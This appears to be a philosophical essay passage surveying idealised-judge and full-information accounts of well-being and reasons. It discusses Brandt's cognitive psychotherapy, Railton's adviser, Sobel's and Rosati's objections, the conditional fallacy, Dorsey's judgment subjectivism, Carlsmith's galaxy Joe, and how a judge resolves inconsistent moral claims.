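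This works well for the drinker, who keeps his desire for gin and loses his desire for what is in the glass. It also works for someone who wants a challenge and decides to climb Aconcagua without realising how arduous it is. She can give up the mountain and look for another challenge. But if the woman with the job offer wants to live abroad for its own sake, her desire is unmotivated, so the adviser has to take it as given, however lonely she would be. Tubert grants that an unmotivated desire can depend on a false belief, as when somebody wants a round square, and thinks an adviser would be unlikely to recommend acting on it. But living abroad is possible, so nothing similar discredits the woman's desire.

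Tubert's rule therefore keeps the judge recognisably the same person by leaving most of her ends alone, but it has the same weakness as Reitsma's appeal to actual desires. A theorist who wants to correct ends must let some unmotivated desires change. The idealised woman could surely lose her wish to live abroad and still speak for the actual woman. If she also lost her ambition, her attachment to her family and her taste in friends, she would be much more like Firth's observer. The theorist has to decide how much change is too much, and an accurate view of the options does not settle this.

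### Which attitude to read off

Even if the judge is an improved version of the woman, not all her preferences bear on her own good. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, imagines that, for moral reasons, he would rather see ten thousand acres of rain forest preserved than get an important promotion. The promotion might still be better for him.

Theorists have long tried to avoid this problem by limiting which preferences count. Sidgwick counted only what a man desires for himself and not benevolently for others, Brandt counted only self-interested preferences, and Railton only nonmoral ones. Sobel complains that they say little about how to identify such preferences. It also doesn't help to treat a preference as necessary, but not sufficient, for one option to be better for a person than another. On that view, the promotion could be better for her only if she preferred it, so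 her preference for the forest would show that it was not.

Mark Overvold proposed a stricter test. A desire bears on a person's well-being only if the desired outcome logically requires her to exist at the time it holds. The test rightly excludes her desire for the forest to survive, since that could happen without her, and it includes her desire to be promoted, since she must exist for that to happen. But it also includes a desire to be the one who donates a kidney to a stranger, because she must exist to donate it, even though she may want to do so purely for the stranger's sake. Sobel thought in 1997 that no subjectivist had found a convincing way to separate the two kinds of preference.

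An account could try to avoid the problem by asking what the idealised judge *believes* is good for her, since she would list the forest only if she thought that she herself would benefit from it. Dale Dorsey, who defends an account of this kind, has another reason for it, which Kelley explains in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* with the case of a recovering addict. The addict desires a drug but does not value it, and Dorsey thinks it would be alienating to say that the drug is good for her because she craves it. He identifies valuing something, in the sense that matters for well-being, with believing under the proper conditions that it is good for oneself.

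### What the judge would be believing

A belief about what is good has a content, and an account that uses the belief to explain goodness has not yet explained that content. Let X be any option:

X is good = the idealised judge would believe that **X is good**.

X is good = the idealised judge would believe that **the idealised judge would believe that X is good**.

We get the second line by replacing the bold words in the first with the whole explanation. "X is good" still appears at the end, so we can repeat the substitution as often as we like without finding out what the judge believes. Because of this regress, the explanation fails if the theorist meant it to tell us what "good" means.

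She may have meant only to say what makes things good, leaving the word "good" with its ordinary meaning. There are respectable precedents for this, such as paper notes, which are money partly because people believe they are. But that belief has some further content, such as that shops will accept the notes in exchange for goods. A theorist of value would have to say what further content the judge's belief has. If the judge believes that X has some feature she could detect in it, then X seems to be good because it has that feature, not because she believes it does. Without such a feature, it is hard to see what she has come to believe.

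Firth avoids the regress by using a reaction that a psychologist could identify without using ethical terms. If the reaction is a feeling of approval, for example, the observer can have it without first judging that the act is right.

David Lewis offered a different non-belief response in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). On his account, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, where "we" means the speaker and people like him. To value a thing is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he did not desire it. Neither desiring a thing nor desiring to desire it involves a belief about value, so there is nothing to substitute back into the formula. Lewis does need to exclude desires to desire that depend on a reward for having the desire. If a millionaire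 offered someone a prize for wanting to eat mud, she might very much want to have that desire without valuing mud.

David Wiggins and John McDowell accept the circularity but think it harmless, and neither is trying to reduce value to something else. McDowell, like Jurjako, compares values with colours. Defining red by what looks red is circular, since nobody could explain "looks red" to someone with no idea of red, but we can still learn something from the definition about how colour is related to experience. McDowell thinks the comparison is incomplete, however, because a dangerous animal *merits* fear as well as causing it. Wiggins similarly explains values through the responses they make appropriate, and thinks that people refine both together, for instance by arguing about whether a joke is really funny.

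Their position is consistent, and probably closer to how people argue about value. But if we accept it, we can no longer hope to find a reference value by a procedure that we can describe without evaluating anything. To learn whether the woman's enthusiasm for the job is merited, we would have to think about what is good about the job, rather than let her idealised self's reaction settle the matter.

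### Felicity and Mallory

Assuming Dorsey can explain what the judge's belief is about, his account is roughly that a thing is good for a person if and only if she would believe it was good for her once her beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered what the thing might be like. The coherence condition deals with someone who thinks that being a philosopher is good for her but that none of the activities it consists of are. Full consideration deals with someone who thinks being a philosopher is good for her because she expects it to make her rich and famous.

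Kelley asks what follows for welfare nihilists, people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. In his example, Felicity becomes a welfare nihilist in graduate school, after a seminar on the metaphysics of value. She goes on to have a very happy marriage, loving children, a successful career and many friends, becomes an expert pianist, and dies painlessly at 85. Her beliefs about her own good are coherent, because she believes that nothing is good for her, and we can imagine that thinking fully about her marriage and her music never changes her mind. On Dorsey's account, then, nothing after the seminar was good for her.

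The same reasoning applies to harm. Mallory takes a similar seminar and comes to the same conclusion, but later her government imprisons and tortures her. Her partner divorces her, her children despise her, and she dies at the hands of her captors. Dorsey does not say what makes a thing bad for someone, so Kelley supplies the obvious counterpart, that she would believe it bad for her under the proper conditions. Mallory would not believe this about the torture, so it does not harm her, and the rest of her life has no value for her, just as Felicity's has none for Felicity. A person thinking only of herself would have no reason to prefer Felicity's future to Mallory's.

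A defender might complain that Kelley begs the question by assuming that Felicity benefits. Kelley replies that a counterexample always relies on a verdict that a determined defender can reject. This reply is fair, particularly since his comparison does not require us to agree on how good or bad either life is in absolute terms. Hedonists and desire theorists, who disagree about much else, can both explain why Felicity's life goes better.

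Eden Lin had already raised a similar difficulty about newborn babies, who can be well or badly off but presumably have no beliefs about their own good. Dorsey answered that different relations connect different kinds of beings with their good, and that the relation changes when a child becomes able to value things. This answer does not help with Felicity because, as Kelley points out, she can form beliefs about her good but thinks that all such beliefs would be false.

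Perhaps Felicity's idealised self would give up her nihilism. On the tracking reading, she might notice that her marriage is good for her, but on the fixing reading there is nothing to notice until she believes it. Teaching her Dorsey's theory would not help either. If she accepted it and asked whether her marriage is good for her, either answer would be right once she believed it. The theory therefore gives her no reason to choose one belief over the other, which makes the regress a practical problem for the judge as well.

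Accounts that rely on a desire or a feeling handle this case better. Felicity never stopped wanting her husband's company, and presumably has no wish to stop, so Lewis can say she values it whatever she thinks about the metaphysics.

### The angry squash player

Even after a theorist has chosen a judge and a response, the instruction "find out what she would want" is ambiguous. It could mean what the idealised judge would want for herself, or what she would want her present self to do. Tubert calls the first the exemplar model and the second the advisor model.

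Smith illustrates the difference with a case adapted from Gary Watson. A woman suffers a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her calm and rational self would want to walk over and shake hands. On the exemplar model, the loser therefore has a reason to do the same. But if she walked over, she would be unable to resist hitting her opponent.

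On the advisor model, the calm self considers the actual player, including her temper. She knows what would happen if the loser came within reach of her opponent, so she wants the loser to stay away. As Philip Pettit and Smith describe it, the loser has reason to "leave the court without saying a word and calm herself down". The calm self has the same information and the same character in both models. Her advice differs from her example because only the calm self could safely approach the opponent.

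The difference also affects the size of an error. Suppose the angry player rates walking over to her opponent at 90. Her calm self might rate the walk at 70 if she were to make it herself, but at 5 if the angry player were to make it. The present judgement is then 20 points too high by the exemplar's standard and 85 by the adviser's. The earlier formula for error left out this choice, because it did not say whose action x was. For advice, it should read

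error(x) = J(x) − R(I(P), x as done by P in P's situation).

Tubert argues that advice has to take account of what people can do, in reply to the objection that the angry player still has a reason to shake hands but is unable to act on it. Nobody would advise a friend to get to work on time by spreading her wings and flying. Williams similarly wrote that "I cannot" stops a piece of advice.

This is convincing for flying, but her temper is less straightforward. If she could cool off in five minutes, the adviser might tell her to do that and then come back to shake hands. If she could control herself with an effort but would not bother, it is unclear whether the adviser should treat her as unable. The more of her failings the adviser takes as given, the less the adviser will ask of her. An adviser who took it as given that she would ignore all advice might as well recommend nothing. A complete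 account must therefore specify which failings belong to the situation and which are mistakes the player ought to correct.

Pettit and Smith hoped that an adviser could also recommend things for reasons that the present person cannot recognise. Tubert objects that the adviser would withdraw such a recommendation once she took that incapacity into account, as she does with the handshake. This objection seems right if the adviser is literally giving advice, since there is little point in telling people what they cannot take in. It is less clearly right if she merely *wants* the person to do something. A parent can want a toddler to stay away from a pond even though he does not understand drowning, and can be glad if he stays away for some other reason.

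### The conditional fallacy

The squash case is an example of a more general mistake, which Shope (1978) named the *conditional fallacy* and found in many areas of philosophy. A philosopher commits this fallacy by explaining some claim p in terms of what would happen if a certain condition held, and overlooking that p's truth could depend on whether the condition actually holds. Robert Johnson later applied the diagnosis to accounts of reasons.

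Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives a simple example. Suppose a person has a reason to do something if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she were fully informed and fully rational. Somebody who lacks important information surely has a reason to go to the library and look it up. But if she were fully informed, she would already have the information and no motive to go. The formula therefore implies that she has no reason to go, because making her fully informed removes the ignorance that gave her the reason.

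Sidgwick's formula has the same problem if we read it as a claim about what a fully informed person would want for himself. Railton avoids this by defining an individual's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation with full information. His informed self would need nothing from the library but could see that his uninformed self does.

Railton's wording also creates a smaller problem. Trying to stay awake sometimes helps people with insomnia fall asleep, so an adviser might want an insomniac to want to stay awake, even though he would benefit from sleep. It is safer to ask what the adviser wants the present person to *have* than what she wants him to want.

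Some versions of the advice model bring the fallacy back. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticises Kate Manne's proposal that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun imagines a woman so introverted that any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She has seen nobody for a long time, is lonely, and has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town. After talking with the adviser, though, she would have had enough company and would not want to call anyone.

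In a different case, a man holding a glass of petrol has a reason to find out what is in it, but a full conversation with his adviser would tell him, and he would no longer want to inquire. Manne has a good reply, which is that the adviser could stop after saying only that the drink is not what he thinks it is. Hyun accepts this but points out that it does not help the introvert, who is exhausted after even the shortest conversation. His objection does not apply to Railton's or Smith's account, however, because on these accounts the adviser never has to talk to the person she advises. The introvert's idealised self only has to want her to call her friend.

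Johnson objects that keeping the adviser at a distance means the model no longer connects reasons with motivation. The calm self wants the angry player to leave the court but has no desire to leave it herself, and the angry player may have none either. Sobel agrees that one version of a person can have a reason that only another version can appreciate. He imagines a food with a singular taste, which people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who has tried it would recommend it to her earlier self but has no reason to taste it again.

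Robertson replies that Williams's view requires only that the consideration *could* motivate the person after sound deliberation. Learning that the food had a singular taste and that she had never tried it could move someone to try it. A person who realises how ignorant she is can decide to go to the library. It does not matter that her fully informed self would stay at home, since the person who has the reason can still act on it.

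Mark Schroeder describes a harder case, in which a man dislikes all parties except successful surprise parties, and his friends are waiting at his house to give him one. He has a reason to go home, but if he learned what it was, there would be no surprise and the reason would disappear. His adviser can still want him to go, so the advice model gives the right verdict. That verdict is enough for a reference value, which we need only to judge whether his plan to stay out late is a mistake. But the man cannot act on the full reason for going home. At most he can act on something vaguer, perhaps a hint that he would be glad if he went, much as Manne's drinker can act on a warning that does not mention petrol. Williams's drinker could put down the glass for the very reason that made drinking from it a mistake, but the advice model does not guarantee that people can always act on such reasons.

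The advice model therefore avoids the conditional fallacy when the problem is that idealising would remove something from the present person's situation, such as her ignorance, temper or loneliness. It helps less when idealising adds something to the adviser. If the adviser is Reitsma's drinker, whom information has made too frightened to order in a bar, he will remember that his present self is thirsty and unafraid. He may still want his present self to stay out of bars, because vividly imagining a mouthful of petrol has made the danger seem so great. Having the adviser respond to the present man's situation does not remove the adviser's fear, which came from the information that was supposed to improve him.

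## What the idealised judge must know

A theorist who asks for an informed judge presumably wants Reitsma's drinker to know about the petrol without becoming afraid of bars, but calling the judge "fully informed" does not rule out the fear. The theorist has to say which facts the judge learns and how he takes them in. Philosophers have given several answers, and between 1988 and 1995 four critics argued that the more ambitious ones cannot work.

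### From one false belief to every possible life

Williams asks the least of the judge, who has to lose his false beliefs and perhaps imagine his options a little better. Richard Brandt asked for much more and, unlike most of his successors, described a procedure. As Velleman explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt defined the good as what it is rational to desire, meaning what a person would desire after *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind and sees what happens to his desires. Nobody tells him what he ought to want, so Brandt could describe the process as "value-free reflection".

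The repetition matters because Brandt thought people acquire many desires and aversions by conditioning. Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four and he has disliked dogs ever since. Telling him once that his neighbour's spaniel is harmless may not change how he feels. If he pictures the harmless spaniel every time he feels the dislike, the association may gradually weaken. Brandt calls an aversion irrational if it would disappear under this treatment and rational, however odd, if it would survive any amount of it.

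Brandt put two limits on the facts. The patient may use only logic, the science of his own day and whatever else public evidence supports. He needs only those items that would affect particular desires, which presumably excludes a thought so bleak that it would leave him wanting nothing. This second limit defines relevance without value words, since a psychologist could in principle find out which thoughts change which desires. But it admits any fact that changes a particular desire, even if the fact has nothing to do with what the desire is for. In Hubin's example, number theory makes a man want to put pebbles in his navel, so the limit would count number theory as relevant.

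If cognitive psychotherapy can use only the science of the day, it might not have removed a young man's wish to smoke in 1900, when a doctor could have told him very little against cigarettes. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objected that such a limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on when he lives.

Railton's judge has no such limit. He is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how a theorist can arrive at such a strong demand. Someone choosing between two films gets no help from facts about them that he cannot understand, so the judge needs the capacity to understand those facts. A judge who understands them still doesn't know how each film would affect him, and Shemmer thinks he could find out only by watching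 both. If the choice is between two lives, the same reasoning leads to a judge who has information about every life open to him, can understand it, and has experienced all of those lives.

### The same facts in other words

Velleman objects that a person can take in a fact only by representing it in some way, and that different representations of the same fact can move her differently. A surgeon can tell a patient that ninety in a hundred people survive an operation or that ten in a hundred die, and patients who hear the first version tend to be more willing to have the operation. The woman with the job offer could read that many people who move abroad are lonely in their first year, picture herself eating alone in a flat on a wet Sunday, or picture that same Sunday as a minor episode in an interesting career.

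Brandt and Railton both ask for vividness. This rules out the dry sentence about loneliness, but it gives no reason to prefer the picture of the flat or the picture of the career. A theorist could require the judge to use every accurate representation, but there are endlessly many, and she would still have to know how long to spend on each. Seeing twenty pictures of the flat and one of the career will leave her in a different frame of mind from seeing the reverse.

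A better reply appeals to Sobel's reason for informing the judge, to give her an accurate sense of what the option would be like. On this view, a picture is vivid enough when it is as vivid as the experience would be. If the Sunday would be mildly dull, a picture that makes her cry is inaccurate.

This gives a standard for experiences, but many relevant facts are not about experiences. It is unclear, for example, how the judge should picture a one in ten thousand chance of a serious accident. If she imagines the accident in detail, it may dominate her thinking, and if she imagines the far more likely year without one, she may ignore the risk. A theorist could perhaps stipulate that the judge's fear shrinks in exact proportion to the probability. But this goes beyond giving her information, because it adds a rule about how much a small risk should matter, which her response was supposed to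 settle.

A person's verdict can also depend on whose life she takes the facts to describe. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, imagines Jackie, who thinks her life is a great success, mainly because of her marriage. She does not know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly this position and judges the woman's life very pitiable. She tells a friend that her own life would not be worth living if that happened to her. That afternoon she discovers the affair. She may now judge that her life is worse than she thought but not pitiable, because she also has friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued.

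When Jackie judged the film, she had the same relevant facts that she later has about herself. Perhaps she was cold and hasty in the cinema, or perhaps she was impartial there and is protecting herself now. Campbell leans towards the informed verdict from inside the life, but admits that the questions are difficult. A theorist who requires only vivid information hasn't said which of Jackie's two verdicts to use.

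### Living other lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel examined how a judge could come to know the lives open to her. She could rely on reports and learn, for example, how many hours a day a monk prays. But nobody can learn what some experiences are like from a description, and such experiences may be central to a life.

Alternatively, she could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But her memories of earlier lives would keep her from experiencing later ones as the people living them do. Sobel's example is a first kiss. If she remembers many kisses from thirty earlier lives, she cannot find out what a first kiss is like for a nervous fifteen-year-old, since part of what it is like is never having done it before. She would have the same trouble with the life of a contented villager who has never thought of living anywhere else.

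Sobel thought it more promising to let her forget. On this *amnesia model*, she lives each life with no memory of the others, then gets all her memories back at the end and compares them. This lets her have a real first kiss, but she has to make the comparison afterwards, when she is no longer innocent, and her view of the kiss may change from moment to moment as she thinks about it. Someone would then have to say which moment counts. Sobel also doubted that a person who suddenly recovered so many lifetimes of memories would be fit to advise anybody. She might go mad, or find her actual self so limited that she wished that self dead. He concluded that the full information approach is unworkable.

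Some of these worries concern human weakness, and a defender can reply that an idealised judge need not be weak. A theorist who has already given the judge an enormous memory can also stipulate that recovering her memories does not drive her mad. This reply does not solve the problem of the first kiss, because no amount of mental strength allows somebody to remember thirty earlier lives and also lack those memories.

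Campbell, whose account builds on Railton's, would have the judge compare lives in pairs, and would accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People choose their favourite ice cream in roughly this way, though they cannot taste two flavours at once. This is a fair answer if the objection is only that the judge's knowledge would be imperfect. She needs only an imperfect memory to see that a year in solitary confinement is worse than a year of teaching, but such a memory helps her less in choosing between two decent lives, each of which would change what she likes.

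### One judge for many selves

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) discusses choices that change the person who makes them. A person may have to decide between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, and whichever she chooses, her loves and aversions will partly change. Rosati argues that no single judge could fully appreciate such lives and still have a point of view from which to compare them.

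Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, explains the argument by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice between ice creams. A person's tastes will be the same whether she chooses liquorice or peach. But if she chooses between a sympathetic life, in which she notices what other people feel, and an obtuse one, in which she never does, her choice will decide whether she develops certain sensibilities or stifles them. She has to feel other people's moods to appreciate the sympathetic life, and be untroubled by them to appreciate the obtuse one. A judge who could appreciate both would have to change her personality to suit whichever life she was considering, so she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

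Shemmer accepts the argument against Railton's view as Railton states it. He takes Rosati and Sobel to be saying that the judge must simultaneously occupy points of view that exclude each other. Norlin says Rosati shows only that such a judge is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Beaulieu (1997) suggested that a good enough memory would let the judge appreciate different viewpoints. She might find the obtuse life cold but remember how restful it once was. That seems possible, but she would then need some way to weigh her present feeling against the remembered one. If she relies on how she feels now, her present personality gives the sympathetic life an advantage.

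Rosati has another argument, which applies even if the judge is possible. She thinks that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathise with them to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but the actual woman may have no empathy. She may then care no more about what her informed self wants than someone who hates chocolate would care that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order the chocolate pie.

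According to Shemmer, Rosati herself is unsure how much this proves. People look for a wider view of their lives because of certain concerns, and they can give authority to an informed self who addresses those concerns, even if she is not the same person in the ordinary sense. Rosati also objects that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's motives include her ideals. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to an informed self who feels what her friends feel. Without that wish, she may have no reason to listen, and a theorist who bases value on attitudes should probably accept this.

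### How much information is enough

Norlin's main reply is that Rosati's arguments work only if "full information" means everything about a person's options. A theorist could instead require the judge to know everything the person is capable of knowing, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept this revised account. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and is free from emotional distress.

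Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also asks for less than full information. He distinguishes a person's *informed* preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options, from the *ideal* preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He thinks theories based on ideal preferences are untenable, and counts the objections of Loeb, Rosati and Sobel among those aimed specifically at them. He finds theories based on informed preferences more plausible, because information and consistency come in degrees. On his view, a person can be better off because she gets what she prefers, even if the preference is incompletely informed.

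This retreat removes the need for a judge who has lived a thousand lives, but it makes the threshold harder to set. Norlin's "capable" could mean what the tactless woman can know this week, or what she could know after learning some empathy through two years of patient friendship. Fumagalli lets the amount of information vary with the person and the choice. Suppose the woman with the job offer rates it at 80 when she knows the salary and duties, at 74 when she has also read about the city, and at 60 after a trial month. She might have accurate information and think carefully at every stage. Her rating of 80 was no mistake if the first stage is enough, but it was 20 points too high if she needs the trial month.

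Requiring her to have more information for a move abroad than for buying a coat, because more is at stake, risks circularity. The stakes are how much better or worse off she could be, and on this view her informed preferences determine that, so we would have to know those preferences before we could decide how well informed they must be. A theorist could use her present preferences to measure the stakes, but those are the preferences that may need correcting. Fumagalli reports a complaint by the economists McQuillin and Sugden that "complete information" is an inescapably normative notion, and "enough information" looks at least as normative.

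### Causes and corrections

Loeb starts with cases in which more information clearly helps. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a certain man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard is less keen when he learns that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. Loeb objects that information can also cause a desire to change without correcting anything.

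Suppose a man who loves sausages tours a sausage factory. The factory is clean and the meat is good, but after an hour of watching the mincers he never wants another sausage. The facts he took in were true, vivid and about sausages, and they affected one particular desire, so they meet Brandt's conditions. Yet he seems to have discovered no mistake in his earlier liking. It would be just as natural to say that the tour put him off something he used to enjoy.

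In Loeb's three cases, the new fact shows that satisfying the person's desire would not get him what he already wanted. The thirsty man wants to stay alive, the second man wants the criminal punished, and the philosopher wants to be paid. This suggests a strict rule that information corrects a desire only if it shows that the desire doesn't serve the person's existing goals. Shemmer reaches a similar rule by asking what Railton's adviser could reasonably want for the person she advises.

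Shemmer's example is a man about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin. If his adviser just wants him to lose the desire to drink, she wants a change of mind that nothing in his own thinking would explain. If she imagines that he has all her information, he becomes a copy of her, and the difference between what is good for her and what is good for him disappears. She could instead imagine that somebody tells him what she wants, but then he needs a reason to go along with it. Shemmer concludes that the adviser may want the man to have a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it on learning that she wants him to. It must be possible to justify the desire to him, or at least to somebody he has good reason to trust.

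The lemonade meets this condition, because the man could in principle have the glass tested and already dislikes what is in it. Vanilla ice cream doesn't meet it if he has only ever eaten chocolate and his adviser, who has tried both, prefers vanilla. Shemmer holds that the taste caused the adviser's preference without justifying it, so the adviser has no justification to pass on to him. She can't argue that vanilla would give him more pleasure, because a desire theory is supposed to explain what pleasure is, not presuppose it. Even if she says that vanilla produces a delight he knows from other foods, he can't check that the two experiences feel alike.

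Shemmer says that this version can avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objection, but he doesn't argue for this. The likely reason is that the adviser can no longer use knowledge of what it was like to live the other lives, except where this bears on goals the person already has. But the rule has unattractive results, as Shemmer points out. A man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film and has a terrible time. The film is a perfectly good action film, but watching it makes him want something subtler. Surely he would have been better off at a drama. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified a change of plan, so his adviser could not reasonably have wanted one. In another example, a homophobic man's informed self has come to respect gay people after two weeks on an island with one. Most readers will think that the actual man would be better off without his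 prejudice, but he could only conclude that his informed self had gone mad. Shemmer leaves his readers to choose between the theory and their intuitions about such cases.

Sobel's later defence of informed desires implies that experience can do more than cause preferences, which would make the choice less stark. By tasting vanilla, a person finds out what it is like to eat, and her new preference is for vanilla as it really is. The visitor to the factory learns nothing on the tour about what it is like to eat a sausage. So a theorist could say that information corrects a desire when it changes the desire by giving the person a more accurate impression of what the option would be like for her. This rule gives the right result for the ice cream, the sausages and the Bond film, which the adviser has sat through.

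A rule that counts only knowledge of what an option is like to experience has trouble with a different visitor, who sees pigs being killed and gives up pork. Pork would taste the same to him as before, so the rule puts him with the squeamish man, though he would protest that he has learned something important about what he was eating. A theorist could widen the rule to cover everything about the option, but that would include the mincers, since they are part of how sausages are made. To separate the two men, she would have to say that an animal's suffering is a reason to stop wanting pork and that the look of minced meat is not. That is a judgement about what matters, which the idealised response was supposed to provide.

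### Information and tampering

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same question by imagining a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Does her idealised self read it? She may well regard the novel as a form of brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

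Carlsmith considers distinguishing persuasion from tampering by whether the influence would have worked with any content. If an orator can convince his audience of anything, his convincing them of egoism does not count in favour of egoism. The same goes for a pattern of flashing pixels that could instil any value its designer chose.

The criterion is sensible for factual beliefs, because an orator who can make people believe anything is no guide to the truth. On the fixing reading, there is no independent truth about value for him to miss, so any objection to his power needs another basis. The criterion also rules out too much. Most people would have loved a different town or family if they had grown up in it, but few would call these attachments the result of tampering. Brandt's procedure would be suspect too. People tend to like things more simply because they have met them often, so when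 a patient repeats facts, some of the change in his desires may have little to do with the facts themselves.

The novel, however, passes the test, because it converts people through its content, and a book about gardening would not have the same effect. So the criterion excludes some ordinary love but admits the case that prompted the question.

Carlsmith's other example is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. He imagines a person who now cares more about other things but would come to agree if she tried it. A theorist who follows Sobel has a good reason to let the judge try the machine, since the judge can hardly know what the bliss is like otherwise. But the judge may also come out with a craving, and ideally she would keep only the knowledge.

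This separation makes reasonable sense for a drug, since a former addict can remember what heroin was like without still being in its power. It makes less sense for other goods. A mother who lost all attachment to her child could remember the school plays and the sleepless nights, but she would not be well placed to say what being a parent is like. Carlsmith stipulates that the machine's rewards do not differ in kind from those of travel, good food or romantic love. If so, a theorist who excludes every desire that comes from reward also excludes most of what people learn by living.

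Carlsmith also asks what a human with full information would be like. No human memory could hold so much, so he imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows him his favourite world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines and compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

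If full information is the standard, galaxy Joe is right by definition, since he is what Carlsmith would become by acquiring it. But as far as Carlsmith can tell, the process might have shown galaxy Joe something precious or turned him into an alien. Carlsmith points out that someone could also enlarge an ant's mind until it knew everything. It would be strange to let the resulting being decide what the ant should value, and he wonders what makes the human case different.

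Shemmer's rule would disqualify galaxy Joe, who cannot justify his advice to Carlsmith or to anyone Carlsmith has reason to trust. That seems welcome, but the rule is harder to accept when applied to a child. Her adult self may love string quartets and be glad that somebody made her practise the violin, but at six she wants nothing that quartets would give her. The rule would therefore stop the adult from wanting the child to acquire that love. Fumagalli's theory avoids galaxy Joe by never requiring so much information, but it leaves open whether the altruist should read even a novel she could finish in a weekend.

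### Writing the information condition

The earlier formula for error wrote the idealised judge as I(P), as if the process needed only a person to work on. Even if we consider only information, it needs at least four further inputs:

I(P; F, m, v, E),

where F is the set of facts, m the form in which the judge takes them in, v their vividness, and E the set of changes that the theorist excludes. For the woman with the job offer, they might look like this:

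- **Facts (F):** everything non-evaluative that bears on her next five years in either place, including what those years would be like for her. The facts must be non-evaluative because, as Fumagalli notes in citing Alexander Sarch, the theory tells us little if the judge has to know the true theory of welfare.
- **Form (m):** figures for risks, stated both as chances of harm and as chances of escaping it, and remembered experience for daily life, seen from inside.
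- **Vividness (v):** as strong as the experience itself would be, with equal time for each option.
- **Excluded changes (E):** cravings, disgust or fear that would remain even if she learned nothing about the options, and boredom from going through the process.

Sobel's appeal to accuracy supports parts of the first three entries. It explains why she needs to know what the years would be like, and why a picture of them should upset her no more than living through them would. It does not explain why five years is the right period, or why she should judge her life from the inside rather than as she would a stranger's. The list of excluded changes is harder to defend, because it has to distinguish what she learns from the process from its other effects on her. As written, the list would not exclude the effect of the novel, which changes her through its content.

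Suppose that living through the five years abroad makes her less attached to her family, so she minds the distance much less. She would rate the job at 75 with her new attitude and at 60 with her old one. If the weaker attachment is part of what she has learned about living abroad, her original rating of 80 was 5 points too high. If it is damage done by the test, her original rating was 20 points too high. She could know every detail of both lives and still not know which new rating to use.

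## How inconsistent judgements are made consistent

A judge who has learned everything the theorist wants her to learn may still hold judgements that conflict. Carlsmith gives an example that draws on Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and children dying far away. A man called Giovanni accepts three claims:

- **(a)** It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
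- **(b)** It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- **(c)** There is no morally relevant difference between these cases.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If letting the child drown is wrong and the cases do not differ, buying the suit is wrong too. If letting the child drown is wrong but buying the suit is permissible, the cases must differ somehow. If buying the suit is permissible and the cases do not differ, letting the child drown is permissible too. Giovanni could know all the empirical facts about both cases and still accept all three claims. An account that requires a consistent judge implies that he must give up at least one, but it does not specify which.

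### Two rules, two answers

Giovanni might give up the claim he is least sure of. Suppose his confidence is 0.95 in (a), 0.80 in (b) and 0.70 in (c). He then gives up (c) and concludes that the cases differ, even if he cannot yet say how. He keeps his present judgement that he may buy the suit, so by this standard that judgement is correct.

Another theorist might give extra weight to general principles, because she suspects that judgements about single cases are more influenced by habit and self-interest. If she multiplies the confidence in (c) by 1.5, it rises to 1.05, which is now a score rather than a probability. Claim (b) then has the lowest score, so Giovanni gives it up, which makes his present judgement about the suit an error. Any weight above 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14, has the same effect. Giovanni is therefore right if the weight is 1.1 and wrong if it is 1.2, and no fact about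 suits or children favours either number.

The second rule also requires the theorist to decide which claims are general. Claim (c) compares two particular cases, but people would usually defend it with a principle, such as that distance does not matter morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes John Rawls's view that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality", among which he included first principles. So the theorist cannot assume that Giovanni's judgements are all particular and his principles all general. If she classes (c) as a judgement about two cases, it gets no extra weight and (b) survives.

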